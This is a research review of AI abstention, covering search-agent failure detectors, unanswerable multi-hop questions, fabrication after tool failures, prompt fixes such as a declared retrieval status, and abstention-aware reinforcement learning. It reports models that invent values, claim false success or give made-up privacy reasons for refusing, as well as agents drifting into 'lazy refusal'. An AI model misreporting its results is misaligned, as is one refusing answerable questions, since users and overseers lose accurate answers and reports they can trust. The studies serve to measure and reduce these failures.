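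Models may be less likely to decline to answer when a passage is related to the question than when it is obviously useless. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked models which disease a drug treats, with "not enough information" as one of the options. Qwen2.5-7B declined 83.8% of the time when the page named neither the disease nor its broader family, but 55.3% of the time when it named only the family. Differences between the questions could explain some of the gap, so the researchers also edited pages that named the exact disease. Replacing the disease's name with that of its family led to 17.4 points less abstention than deleting the sentence that named it. An instruction to decline when the page named only a broad category did not solve the problem.

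Prompting a model to abstain can work well in simpler settings. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models five passages and told them to abstain if the passages were insufficient. When none contained the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage supported a planted wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted one.

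It is unclear why the prompt line was so much weaker in the search-agent experiment, even though its passages also lacked the answer. Setiawan's models had no search tool, had to answer only from the passages, and had to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain". Any of these differences could have made declining easier. Requiring an agent to state this decision explicitly in its final reply would be easy to test.

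### Predicting that a search has failed

A deployed tool has no list of the questions its index can answer, so it needs a detector to predict when a search has failed. The detector's recall is the share of unanswerable runs in which it refuses at least once, and its false-refusal rate is the share of answerable runs in which it does so.

The simplest detector that Chandradevan and colleagues built uses 14 statistics from the search engine's scores, such as the top score and the gap between the first result and later ones, without reading the passages. The researchers set its threshold so that it refused at most 5% of answerable runs in a separate sample. A second detector uses a ranking model that reads each passage together with the query. A third, the model judge, has Qwen3-8B decide whether each passage could support an answer. It removes the passages it rejects and refuses to answer if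 none are left.

These are the results with Qwen3-8B as the agent. Each cell gives Natural Questions first, then HotpotQA.

| Detector | Recall | False refusals | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based predictor | 16.0% / 37.0% | 5.4% / 7.0% | 25.7% / 25.7% |
| Ranking model, 5% target | 25.7% / 39.3% | 4.3% / 6.0% | 29.2% / 32.0% |
| Ranking model, 10% target | 46.3% / 61.0% | 8.2% / 11.3% | 45.1% / 45.0% |
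| Model judge | 61.1% / 71.0% | 28.4% / 34.3% | 53.7% / 57.0% |
| Perfect knowledge of each question | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 90.7% / 97.3% |

The score-based predictor adds almost no delay, but it misses most failures. The judge catches more, though it also refuses about three in ten answerable questions. Even a detector that recognised every search affected by the deletion would fall short of the last row, because some of an agent's searches would have missed the deleted passages anyway. In a test of that case, Qwen3-8B abstained on 77.8% and 71.7% of the unanswerable questions.

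False refusals barely lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on answerable questions. Even with the judge, it fell by only about one point, perhaps because the model would have got many of the refused questions wrong anyway. False refusals can do more harm to agents that are better at using search results. On HotpotQA, the judge falsely refused at least one search in 51.7% of Haiku 4.5's runs on answerable questions, and Haiku's accuracy fell from 54.0% to 45.3%.

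Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many questions the index cannot answer. If 100 of every 1,000 questions are unanswerable, then at these rates the judge would make Haiku abstain on about 17 more of those 100 and lose about 78 right answers on the other 900. Half the runs in the experiment used unanswerable questions, which makes refusals look more useful than they would be in a system with a good index.

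A threshold that suits one agent may not suit another. The researchers set theirs using Qwen3-8B's queries. On Natural Questions, the score-based predictor gave Haiku at least one false refusal in 13.6% of answerable runs, well above the 5% target. Haiku searched about four times per question, while Qwen searched about once, so the detector had more chances to make a mistake with Haiku. The researchers recommend setting the threshold separately for each agent and monitoring false refusals after launch.

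According to *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026), developers often use an even simpler detector, a fixed cutoff on the raw search score, as in LangChain and LlamaIndex. But a passage can score highly because it covers the right topic and still not meet a condition in the question, such as a date.

Newer detectors do better on their own tests, which use a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RINSE, built by Chen and colleagues, checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model judges them sufficient. It scored 0.837, compared with 0.784 for a frontier model that judged the same passages, and took 36.5 milliseconds per question. A purely score-based detector in *Your Retriever Already Knows* (2026) scored 0.856 on a different collection, where a local model judge scored 0.649. A designer cannot work out from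 these scores how many failures a detector would catch at a 5% false-refusal rate.

The scores also depend on what counts as a failed search. A common shortcut is to count a search as failed if it did not return a passage that annotators had marked as relevant. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) had language models check whether the results of these supposed failures contained the answer. They found it in 28% of cases with the weakest search method and 72% with the strongest. The best detector under the shortcut was a search score that did not use the passages' content, but a model that read the passages did best when tested against the language models' labels.

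Kochergin and Konovalov list the refusal experiment among studies that create unanswerable questions by deleting marked passages. The experiment's filter also removed every other passage with the answer's words, which should prevent most cases where a question can still be answered after the deletion. Its designers acknowledge that they only deleted articles from one encyclopedia, and that questions can be unanswerable for other reasons, including outdated facts and false premises.

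### When one link in the chain has no answer

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, tested questions that are unanswerable even with a perfect index. Each of the 889 questions is a chain of two to five steps, and one step has no valid answer. There are three possible causes:

- **False premise.** One question asks about the league of the team Bo Jackson currently plays for, but he retired in the 1990s.
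- **Unknown answer.** Another asks for the official language of the country that will host the 2050 Olympics.
- **Missing context.** A third asks what criteria "we" had to meet to adopt the euro, without identifying "we".

The broken step can come first, in the middle or last. In the Olympics question it comes in the middle. The agent can identify the Games from a clue but cannot find the host, and it needs the host to find the language.

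The researchers tested ten models with and without a Wikipedia search tool, allowing up to eight searches. They did not tell the models they could decline, and they did not ask for a final answer when the searches ran out. A response counted as a correct refusal only if it identified the actual flaw.

The best model with search, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, correctly refused 42.9% of the questions, and it was the only one that did better with search than without. Across the ten models, search overturned 20.4 to 67.3% of the refusals that had been correct without it, and corrected only 4.2 to 16.9% of the other responses. For example, Kimi-K2.5 without search pointed out that Bo Jackson no longer played for a team. After seven searches, it took his role as an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox as proof that he still played for them, and answered the question.

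All ten models did best when the broken step came last. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B correctly refused 55.4% of those questions, compared with 29.6% when the broken step came first and 31.2% when it came in the middle. A later step gives the agent something else to search for, which may distract it from the broken one.

The rate of correct refusals also varied with the reason a question couldn't be answered. It ranged from 17.1 to 59.0% for false premises, 11.0 to 27.4% for unknown answers and 1.2 to 11.6% for missing context. A passage can directly contradict a false premise, but a model can easily fill in missing context with a guess. In the euro question, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B interpreted "we" as the United Kingdom.

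The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 answered 72.7% of the questions as if they were valid and almost never ran out of searches. Qwen3.6-27B answered 26.1% and ran out of searches without giving a final reply on 54.8%. If a harness then forced an answer, many of those missing replies could become wrong answers. When the models did decline, they identified the flaw in the question 84.7 to 98.4% of the time, so the main difficulty was getting them to decline.

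A search tool that can report finding nothing would suit some of these questions better than others. It could reasonably report that it found no host for the 2050 Olympics. But for the Bo Jackson question, the agent needs the passage about his retirement, which a detector might withhold if it looked only for the name of his current team.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues measured how much such passages help. On unanswerable questions, six models abstained 89 to 99% of the time when every relevant document indicated that there was no answer, but only 16 to 20% of the time when all the relevant documents seemed to support one. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up 13 to 22% of what the searches returned. Adding ten artificial ones to the collection for each question raised average abstention by only 3.6 percentage points, possibly because the search engine ranked them too low for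 the models to see.

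## When a tool returns nothing usable

When a search fails, an agent can still answer a question about Wikipedia topics from memory, and the stronger models often do so correctly. But memory cannot supply a customer's bank balance or yesterday's blood test result. If the tool that provides such a value fails, any figure the model gives is a guess, an out-of-date value or a copy of a faulty result.

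*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model tells the user when a tool returns nothing usable. Under a prompt like those in deployed systems, 14.10% of replies gave either an unsupported value or a false reason for withholding one. No replies did this when the tool reported that it had failed.

### A tool call that cannot succeed

The benchmark has 1,024 questions about 16 invented company systems, including banking, staff records, flights and medical results. Each question asks for an exact value, such as a patient's latest hemoglobin reading. All names and values are fictional.

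The agent has one tool, with a description of what it can look up. The harness forces the agent to call the tool on the first turn, allows more calls on the next two turns, and blocks them after that. Every call returns the same unusable result, so retrying cannot help. The run ends when the agent writes a reply, or after eight turns.

There are eight types of failure, in equal numbers. The tool signals two of them, a timeout and a server error, by returning the status "error". For the other six, it returns the status "ok" but no usable value.

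The main results cover only the 688 questions that ask for something within the tool's description. For the other 336, the reply "this tool doesn't provide that" is true, but the model that judged the replies tended to mark such refusals as false.

In one example, a user asks for an account balance and the tool returns "#Zx!!" where the number should be. Sethi and colleagues sort the possible replies into four types:

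| Type of reply | Example | Counted as dishonest? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | "The account service returned an unreadable value, so I cannot give you the balance." | No |
| Refusal with a false reason | "I am not able to access account balances." | Yes |
| Hedged answer | "The balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted." | No |
| Fabrication | "The current balance is $4,182.30." | Yes |

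The refusal is false because the tool is meant to look up balances. It would also mislead the company, which might think a rule caused the refusal and never learn that the account service was broken.

Only one of 5,111 replies was a hedged answer, so a model that passed a bad value to the user almost never warned them about it.

The fabrication category includes replies such as "The current balance is #Zx!!", which a customer would recognise as broken but a program reading the reply might not. It also covers replies that treat missing data as zero. The published rates count both together with invented figures, so they overstate how often a person would be deceived.

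### Failures with and without an error signal

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. The deployment-style prompt told it to base its answer on the value returned by the tool, while the neutral prompt left that instruction out. These are the shares of dishonest replies:

| What the tool returned | Status | Neutral prompt | Deployment-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
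| Timeout | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" instead of the value | ok | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted text | ok | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date information or an unavailable value | ok | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | ok | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| All failures | | 10.17% | 14.10% |

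The overall rates depend on the benchmark's even mix of failures. Under the deployment-style prompt, the rate for the six unsignalled types alone was about 19%. A system whose tools mostly time out should do better than 14.10%, and one whose database often hides values could do much worse.

Sethi and colleagues attribute almost all the variation to the signal, but the unsignalled failures differ greatly from one another. What the tool returns in place of the answer seems to matter too. A response that stops before the balance leaves an obvious gap, whereas "[REDACTED]" gives the model something to repeat.

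A partial result can be hard to spot. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and made one tool fail in each run. When the tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. When the operating system refused permission, 15.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer and 78.1% in an honest failure. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

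To test whether the tool's output was responsible for the fabrication, the researchers made the same tool fail at the same point and changed only what it returned. Fabrication occurred in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents noticed when a tool call went wrong. They treated 91.3% of explicit errors as problems, compared with 58.8% of plausible wrong values, such as a number changed by 20 to 60%. They also reported a problem after 26.8% of calls that had worked, so some of that 58.8% may have been suspicion that had little to do with the wrong value.

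More reasoning does not clearly solve this problem. In Kraishan's tests, reasoning models detected failures 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. But when Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Both results can hold because Kraishan compared different models, while Kaynar and colleagues changed how the same models worked.

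### What the prompts leave out

Sethi and colleagues also read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks. None included instructions for responding when a tool failed or returned something useless. Frameworks have rules for a run that reaches its step limit, but an agent that gets a useless bank balance from a tool can reply long before reaching that limit.

The researchers ran the benchmark with three of these prompts. The dishonest rate was 12.06% with the prompt from smolagents, 13.41% with the one from LlamaIndex and 24.67% with the one from CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents. Of the prompts tested, CrewAI's has the firmest instruction to give a final answer.

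The CrewAI figure is not directly comparable with the 14.10%, and some of the difference may come from the method. For CrewAI and LlamaIndex, the researchers replayed a tool call and collected a single reply instead of running the agent live, and they used all the questions instead of the 688. CrewAI's prompt also insists on an answer, but it differs from the others in other ways too, so the comparison cannot show that this wording caused the higher rate.

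Developers may not know what these prompts contain. CrewAI's *Customizing Prompts* warns that the framework adds instructions automatically, including "I MUST use these formats, my job depends on it!" for agents without tools. Developers can add the missing instruction by replacing the default text.

An instruction to rely on the tool can increase fabrication, probably because it assumes that the tool returned something reliable. Compared with the neutral prompt, it raised the fabrication rate by 5.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.2 for gpt-oss-120b, 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 17.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. However, a stricter version gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a dishonesty rate of 12.06%, slightly lower than with the ordinary version.

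Safety wording in a prompt can lead a model to give a false reason for refusing when a tool returns nothing usable. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested four older models with tools that returned empty or malformed results. With a neutral prompt, one of 396 replies was a refusal with a false reason. With an added instruction to prioritise privacy and data security, 15 of 380 were, and nine of those 15 involved a tool for fetching medical records. One model told a user who asked for a patient's allergy history that "privacy and security protocols" prevented access, when the tool had returned no usable data.

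Such refusals are much rarer than fabrications. In Sethi and colleagues' main test, refusals accounted for 1 of the 97 dishonest replies under the deployment-style prompt and 12 of the 70 under the neutral one.

### Declaring the status before answering

To fix this, Sethi and colleagues propose a short addition to the prompt. The model must write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. It must choose FAILED if the tool gave it no usable value. The instruction's examples include error messages, empty or redacted results, unreadable text and data in the wrong format. The researchers call the addition a single sentence, although the full text runs to several lines.

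They compared it with two instructions that told the model to check the tool's result but did not name an alternative to answering:

| Prompt | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| Rely on the tool's value | 14.10% |
| Rely on the tool's value, and check it | 6.54% |
| Check the tool's value (no instruction to rely on it) | 4.51% |
| Rely on the tool's value, check it, and declare OK or FAILED | 0.87% |

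With the status line, the number of dishonest replies fell from 97 to 6. It corrected 92 and introduced one new one.

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a permitted alternative to answering. Under the original prompt, the user wants a balance and the developer wants an answer based on the tool's value. If the tool returns "[REDACTED]", no reply described in the prompt would satisfy both. If the prompt also allows the reply FAILED, the model can follow its instructions without giving a balance.

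That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The new text also lists the kinds of failure to look for, including the redacted placeholders that had caused the most trouble. And it makes the model write the status line first, so the word FAILED is already in the reply when the model starts its explanation. The list and the status line would have to be tested separately to show which one produces the effect.

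A second study, *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern with newer models. The researchers showed six models a user's request and a failed tool call, then had people grade 3,600 replies. They counted a reply as a false success if the model wrongly claimed to have done something, such as running a test. One prompt told the model not to claim anything it had not observed. Another required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

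| Model | False success: ordinary prompt | With honesty instruction | With four fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| Average of all six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

Differences in the requests probably explain why the first column doesn't match the finding that models report signalled failures honestly, even though these failures were visible too. Some of Zhu and colleagues' users demanded a choice between fixed options or asked the model to hide the failure. For the three models in the table, forced-choice requests produced false success 85.0% of the time under the ordinary prompt, while neutral requests produced almost none. An error signal may be enough to get an honest report when the question is plain, but not when the request leaves no room to report a failure. A harness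 that accepts only "yes" or "no" creates the same problem.

For long tasks, Anthropic similarly advises having Claude Fable 5 check each claim in a progress report against a tool result. In the company's tests, this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

Instructions for handling a tool failure help only if the model can recognise the failure. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication after a permission error fell from 15% to 6%, but when the tool returned partial data, it went from 38% to 40%. In Kraishan's experiment, telling two models to check each result briefly had no measurable effect on how often they noticed a failure. An agent that mistakes half a table for the whole table would probably report its status as OK.

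The status line was also less effective in other prompts. On the eight subject areas that Sethi and colleagues held out for a final test, it cut the dishonest rate with CrewAI's prompt from 28.29% to 6.09%. Across the full set, the rate fell from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's prompt and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents' prompt. The 5.81% represents about 40 dishonest replies, compared with six under the researchers' own prompt. They did not test the status line on the three other models, which received only an instruction to check the result. This instruction reduced fabrication in all three, significantly in two.

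### Choosing a fallback from the status line

The harness can read the status line with a simple text match and choose what to return:

- **FAILED.** The harness can try another source, pass the question to a person, or tell the user which tool failed. It should write that message itself, because Sethi and colleagues saw some replies in which the model correctly declared FAILED and then gave a false reason.
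- **No status line.** The harness should treat the reply as a failure or ask the model again. In the benchmark, 45.8 to 49.1% of these replies were fabrications.
- **OK.** The harness can return the answer, after any other checks it has.

This is more dependable than searching for keywords. Singh built a detector that looked for terms such as "privacy" and "not authorized" after a failed call. It missed the one false refusal under the neutral prompt, in which the model claimed that the task exceeded the limits of its functions.

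According to Sethi and colleagues, 99.69 to 99.89% of FAILED declarations came with an honest report. Every tool in the benchmark was broken, so this does not show that the model can tell a broken tool from a working one. A model that wrote FAILED every time would have looked perfect. Zhu and colleagues did not include working tools either.

Even a low rate of false alarms could outweigh the benefit. If a tool failed on 100 of 10,000 calls, the status line would prevent about 13 dishonest replies at the benchmark's rates. If the model also wrote FAILED after 1% of the 9,900 calls that worked, the harness would withhold 99 good answers. The line would then be worth adding only if a wrong answer did more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer did good. That could well be true of blood results, but probably not of stock levels. A developer can measure the false alarm rate by running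 the same prompt on calls known to have worked.

### Making the tool report the failure

Models handle reported failures much better than silent ones, so a developer can also try to turn silent failures into reported ones before they reach the model. Sethi and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to outside systems, already lets a tool mark its result as an error. A tool can also publish a schema that sets out the fields and data types its results must contain, and the standard recommends that the receiving program check each result against it. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a similar error flag for Claude. If a weather service is down, the developer returns the error message with the flag set, and Claude tells the user that the service is unavailable.

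The schema could require the bank balance to be a number. The harness would then reject "#Zx!!", "[REDACTED]", an empty value or a missing field, and pass the model an error. A text field, such as a flight's status, would need a list of permitted values, because "[REDACTED]" would pass a check for text.

An out-of-date balance would still pass, since it is a valid number. Out-of-date or unavailable values accounted for 16 of the 97 dishonest replies under the deployment-style prompt. Catching an old balance requires the tool to send the time of the last update and the developer to decide how old is too old.

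Fabrication is even harder to prevent when a tool returns partial data. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that used code to check whether the main values in an answer appeared in the tools' results, and to recalculate totals. A second model also watched the run after an error appeared. Together, the code checks and the second model cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. With partial data, however, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the code checks alone did not reduce it. The $32,000 total would pass recalculation because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. The harness could catch the error only if the database also reported how many rows there should have been.

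## Rewarding a model for saying it has no answer

A status line or a refusal from the search tool makes it easier for a model to admit that it has no answer, but neither explains why models so readily answer anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by four researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attributes much of this tendency to how developers score models.

### Why guessing scores better

Most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining, and on average it scores higher whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that guesses a random date for a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point per question.

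The four researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Besides scoring, the first stage of training also contributes to made-up answers. The model learns by predicting text, and this alone produces errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers' theory predicts that the model will make up at least 20% of birthdays at this stage. Later training could teach it to decline, but that would lower its score on most benchmarks. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit but may still rate an abstention below an answer that contains errors.

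OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%. The older model ranks first by accuracy, but with one point deducted for each error, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

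The argument proves that the incentive exists. It does not measure how much of any particular model's guessing comes from it.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. A question might include the instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right one gains 1 and "I don't know" scores zero. Some school and university entrance exams have long worked this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

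The researchers want these rules added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few separate tests for made-up answers would have little influence against hundreds that reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, calls tests with these rules "open-rubric" evaluations. They check whether a model abstains more often as the stated penalty rises.

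The main objection is that no single penalty suits every question, product and user. The researchers concede that matching the penalty to real harm is impractical and that any threshold may be somewhat arbitrary. A leaderboard with a 90% confidence threshold might suit a hospital but mislead someone choosing a model for quiz questions.

They reply that an explicit threshold lets the same model do well at every setting, because the model can adjust to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to adjust to the stated scoring in the broken-search experiment. But a model also has to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right, and the DeepSeek model assigned near-certainty to many wrong maths answers.

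Rewarding abstention too much can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. This happened easily in experiments with search agents.

### Search agents that learn only from the final answer

A model with a search tool still has an incentive to guess, because the usual scoring favours a guess when the search fails. Developers also use that scoring to train many search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

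Suppose an agent attempts the bridge question 16 times during training. It guesses the right age, 38, twice and a wrong age 13 times, and once it reports that it found no birth year. The two right guesses score 1 and everything else scores 0. A common training method compares each score with the group's average, here 0.125, and reinforces the attempts above it. The honest report falls as far below the average as the wrong ages do. If no attempt is right, all 16 scores are equal and the agent learns nothing from them, so abstaining is never reinforced in either case.

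Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, used two methods to train Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia. One was reinforcement learning from scratch. The other gave the model a "cold start" by first training it on 5,000 successful searches by gpt-oss-120b, a larger model. They averaged the agents' results across HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

Although the prompt allowed the reply "not enough information", agents that got no reward for abstaining declined 1.7% of questions after training from scratch and 1.2% after a cold start. They answered 49% and 44% wrongly, respectively. Reinforcement learning does not fully explain the cold-start result, because the cold-start model never declined a question before that stage either, and the final-answer reward did not reward it for starting to. This is consistent with Search-R1's tendency to answer even after its search tool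 returns a refusal.

### A reward that depends on the question

Zhang, Fan and colleagues propose abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL). A right answer still scores 1 and a wrong one 0, but an abstention now earns an amount that differs from question to question:

1. Before this training starts, an agent that has had no reward for abstaining attempts each training question. Its estimated chance of being right is p, with a minimum of 0.05.
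2. The base reward for abstaining is 1 − p^γ. The researchers choose γ, which they call the "courage" factor. Lower values make abstaining less attractive.
3. During training, the program lowers the reward if the agent abstains more often than expected and raises it if the agent abstains less often.

Suppose the agent has a 25% chance of getting the bridge question right, so p is 0.25. With γ = 1, the base reward for abstaining is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. With γ = 0.5, p^γ = √0.25 = 0.5, so the base reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

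The agent chooses whether to answer or abstain after it has searched. If it has found a page that makes its answer 90% likely to be right, answering earns 0.9 on average. If it has found nothing, abstaining earns more. The base reward therefore sets how confident the agent must be for answering to be the better choice, which is 75% with γ = 1 and 50% with γ = 0.5. If the agent had to choose before searching, it would do better to abstain in both cases, because answering earns only 0.25 on average.

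The threshold depends on how hard the question is for the agent, not on how much harm an error does. If p is 0.9 and γ is 1, abstaining earns only 0.1, so the training favours even a doubtful answer. But a wrong answer can harm a user just as much on an easy question as on a hard one. The rule makes more sense as a way to keep the agent searching, because declining takes much less work than a multi-step search, and Zhang, Fan and colleagues found that agents drift towards what they call "lazy refusal".

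The third step guards against that drift. The expected abstention rate is the average base reward across a batch of questions. Suppose it is 40%, but the agent abstains 60% of the time. Since 60% is a third of the way from 40% to 100%, the program moves every abstention reward a third of the way from its base amount to −1. A base reward of 0.75 falls to about 0.17. If the agent abstained on everything, each abstention would score −1, lower than a wrong answer.

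If the agent instead abstained 20% of the time, halfway from 40% to zero, the reward would rise halfway to 1, to 0.875. The program smooths the abstention rate over successive batches so that the reward does not swing with every random change.

### Simpler methods that failed

A small fixed reward for abstaining can lead a model to abstain on almost every question. When abstaining earned 0.05 and a right answer earned 1, the agent trained from scratch declined 99.9% of questions and got none right.

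An untrained search agent is rarely right, but it can always earn the reward for abstaining. Keeping that reward small probably did little to discourage abstaining, because the training method rescales the scores within each group of attempts. If 15 attempts are wrong and one abstains, a reward of 0.05 reinforces the abstention as strongly as a reward of 1 would. AWA-RL avoids this problem because its reward for abstaining falls, and can turn negative, when the agent abstains too much.

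Mixing unanswerable questions into the training had unpredictable effects. When trained from scratch, the agent declined 6.0% of test questions if 10% of the training questions were unanswerable, 29.3% if 20% were, and 52.2% if 30% were. With the 30% mixture, its accuracy fell to 30.5%. When trained after a cold start, the agent never declined more than 1.8% of test questions with the same mixtures. It almost never abstained to begin with, so there may have been too few abstentions to reinforce.

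The researchers also tried adding refusals to the examples the model copied before reinforcement learning. The agent then declined 11 to 13% of questions, whether refusals made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples.

### Fewer wrong answers for a small loss of right ones

Zhang, Fan and colleagues got their preferred result with γ = 0.2 after a cold start. Precision rose from 0.559 to 0.662, while accuracy over all questions fell from 0.552 to 0.529. The agent declined 19.2% of questions. The published rates imply these results per 1,000 questions, all after a cold start:

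| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 436 | 12 | 116 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 488 | 273 | 239 | 215 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 438 | 141 | 421 | 297 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 529 | 279 | 192 | 250 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 458 | 159 | 383 | 299 |

AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 produced 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones than training with no reward for abstaining. This is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about a seventh of the benefit of a right one. AWA-RL also produced 41 more right answers than the fixed reward of 0.2, with nearly the same number of wrong ones.

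For a user who loses a point on each error, though, the agent does better with γ = 1 than with γ = 0.2, and a fixed reward of 0.6 does about as well as γ = 1. The researchers favour 0.2 because they rank agents by the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy, which puts more weight on keeping right answers. After a cold start, the advantage of question-specific rewards is clear when errors are lightly penalised and mostly disappears when they are heavily penalised.

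The advantage is much larger without a cold start, where every fixed reward tested left the agent declining over 90% of questions. With AWA-RL at γ = 0.2, the agent declined 24.6% and its accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 49.3% with no reward for abstaining. With γ = 1, accuracy dropped to 32.2%, and even precision was slightly lower than with no reward, perhaps because the agent abstained so often that it never learned to search well.

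All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and questions about Wikipedia topics. The researchers dropped training questions that the agent always or never got right, and the test questions all have answers. The results therefore show an agent declining questions that are hard for it, and may not carry over to cases where a tool is broken or the index lacks the answer. A developer also has to do a trial run to estimate p and find a good γ by experiment.

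The method may also serve some users worse than others. Models tend to know less about minority cultures and less widely spoken languages, so questions about them have a lower p and a higher reward for abstaining. With γ = 0.2, the base reward is about 0.10 for a question with p = 0.6 and about 0.45 for one with p = 0.05. Zhang, Fan and colleagues warn that people who ask about such subjects might keep getting "not enough information".

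### How often current models guess

Much larger public models differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. In the current version, models answer 3,000 questions from memory, without tools, in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a net score from −100 to 100, adding a point for each right answer, subtracting one for each wrong answer and giving zero for an abstention. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered in part or declined. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a net score of 50 and a hallucination rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%.

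In autumn 2026, the rates for leading models ran from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The 59% comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which also ranks Astra second for accuracy, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the figures for both Gemini models and for Claude Opus 5.5. The number of wrong answers in this table, Opus's accuracy and Fable's guessing rate follow from the published scores:

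| Model | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | about 2 | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58 | 4 to 5 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | about 12 | about 57% | 67 |

A model can have a high guessing rate and still give few wrong answers. Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer, but there are few such questions, so it makes fewer errors than Opus 5.5. A low rate does not require much knowledge either, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates how this can happen with a question in Māori: a model that knows no Māori can simply decline, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough.

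Fable 5.2 beats Gemini 4 Argon until a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Above that ratio, Argon does better because it declines to answer more often and so gives fewer wrong answers, which outweighs the additional right answers Fable gives.

The guessing rate can also change with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium. Rates from different tests are not comparable, even when they share a name. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and later changed it to 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model on its own test.

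Scores have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement from 13 to Fable's 67 is larger than it looks.

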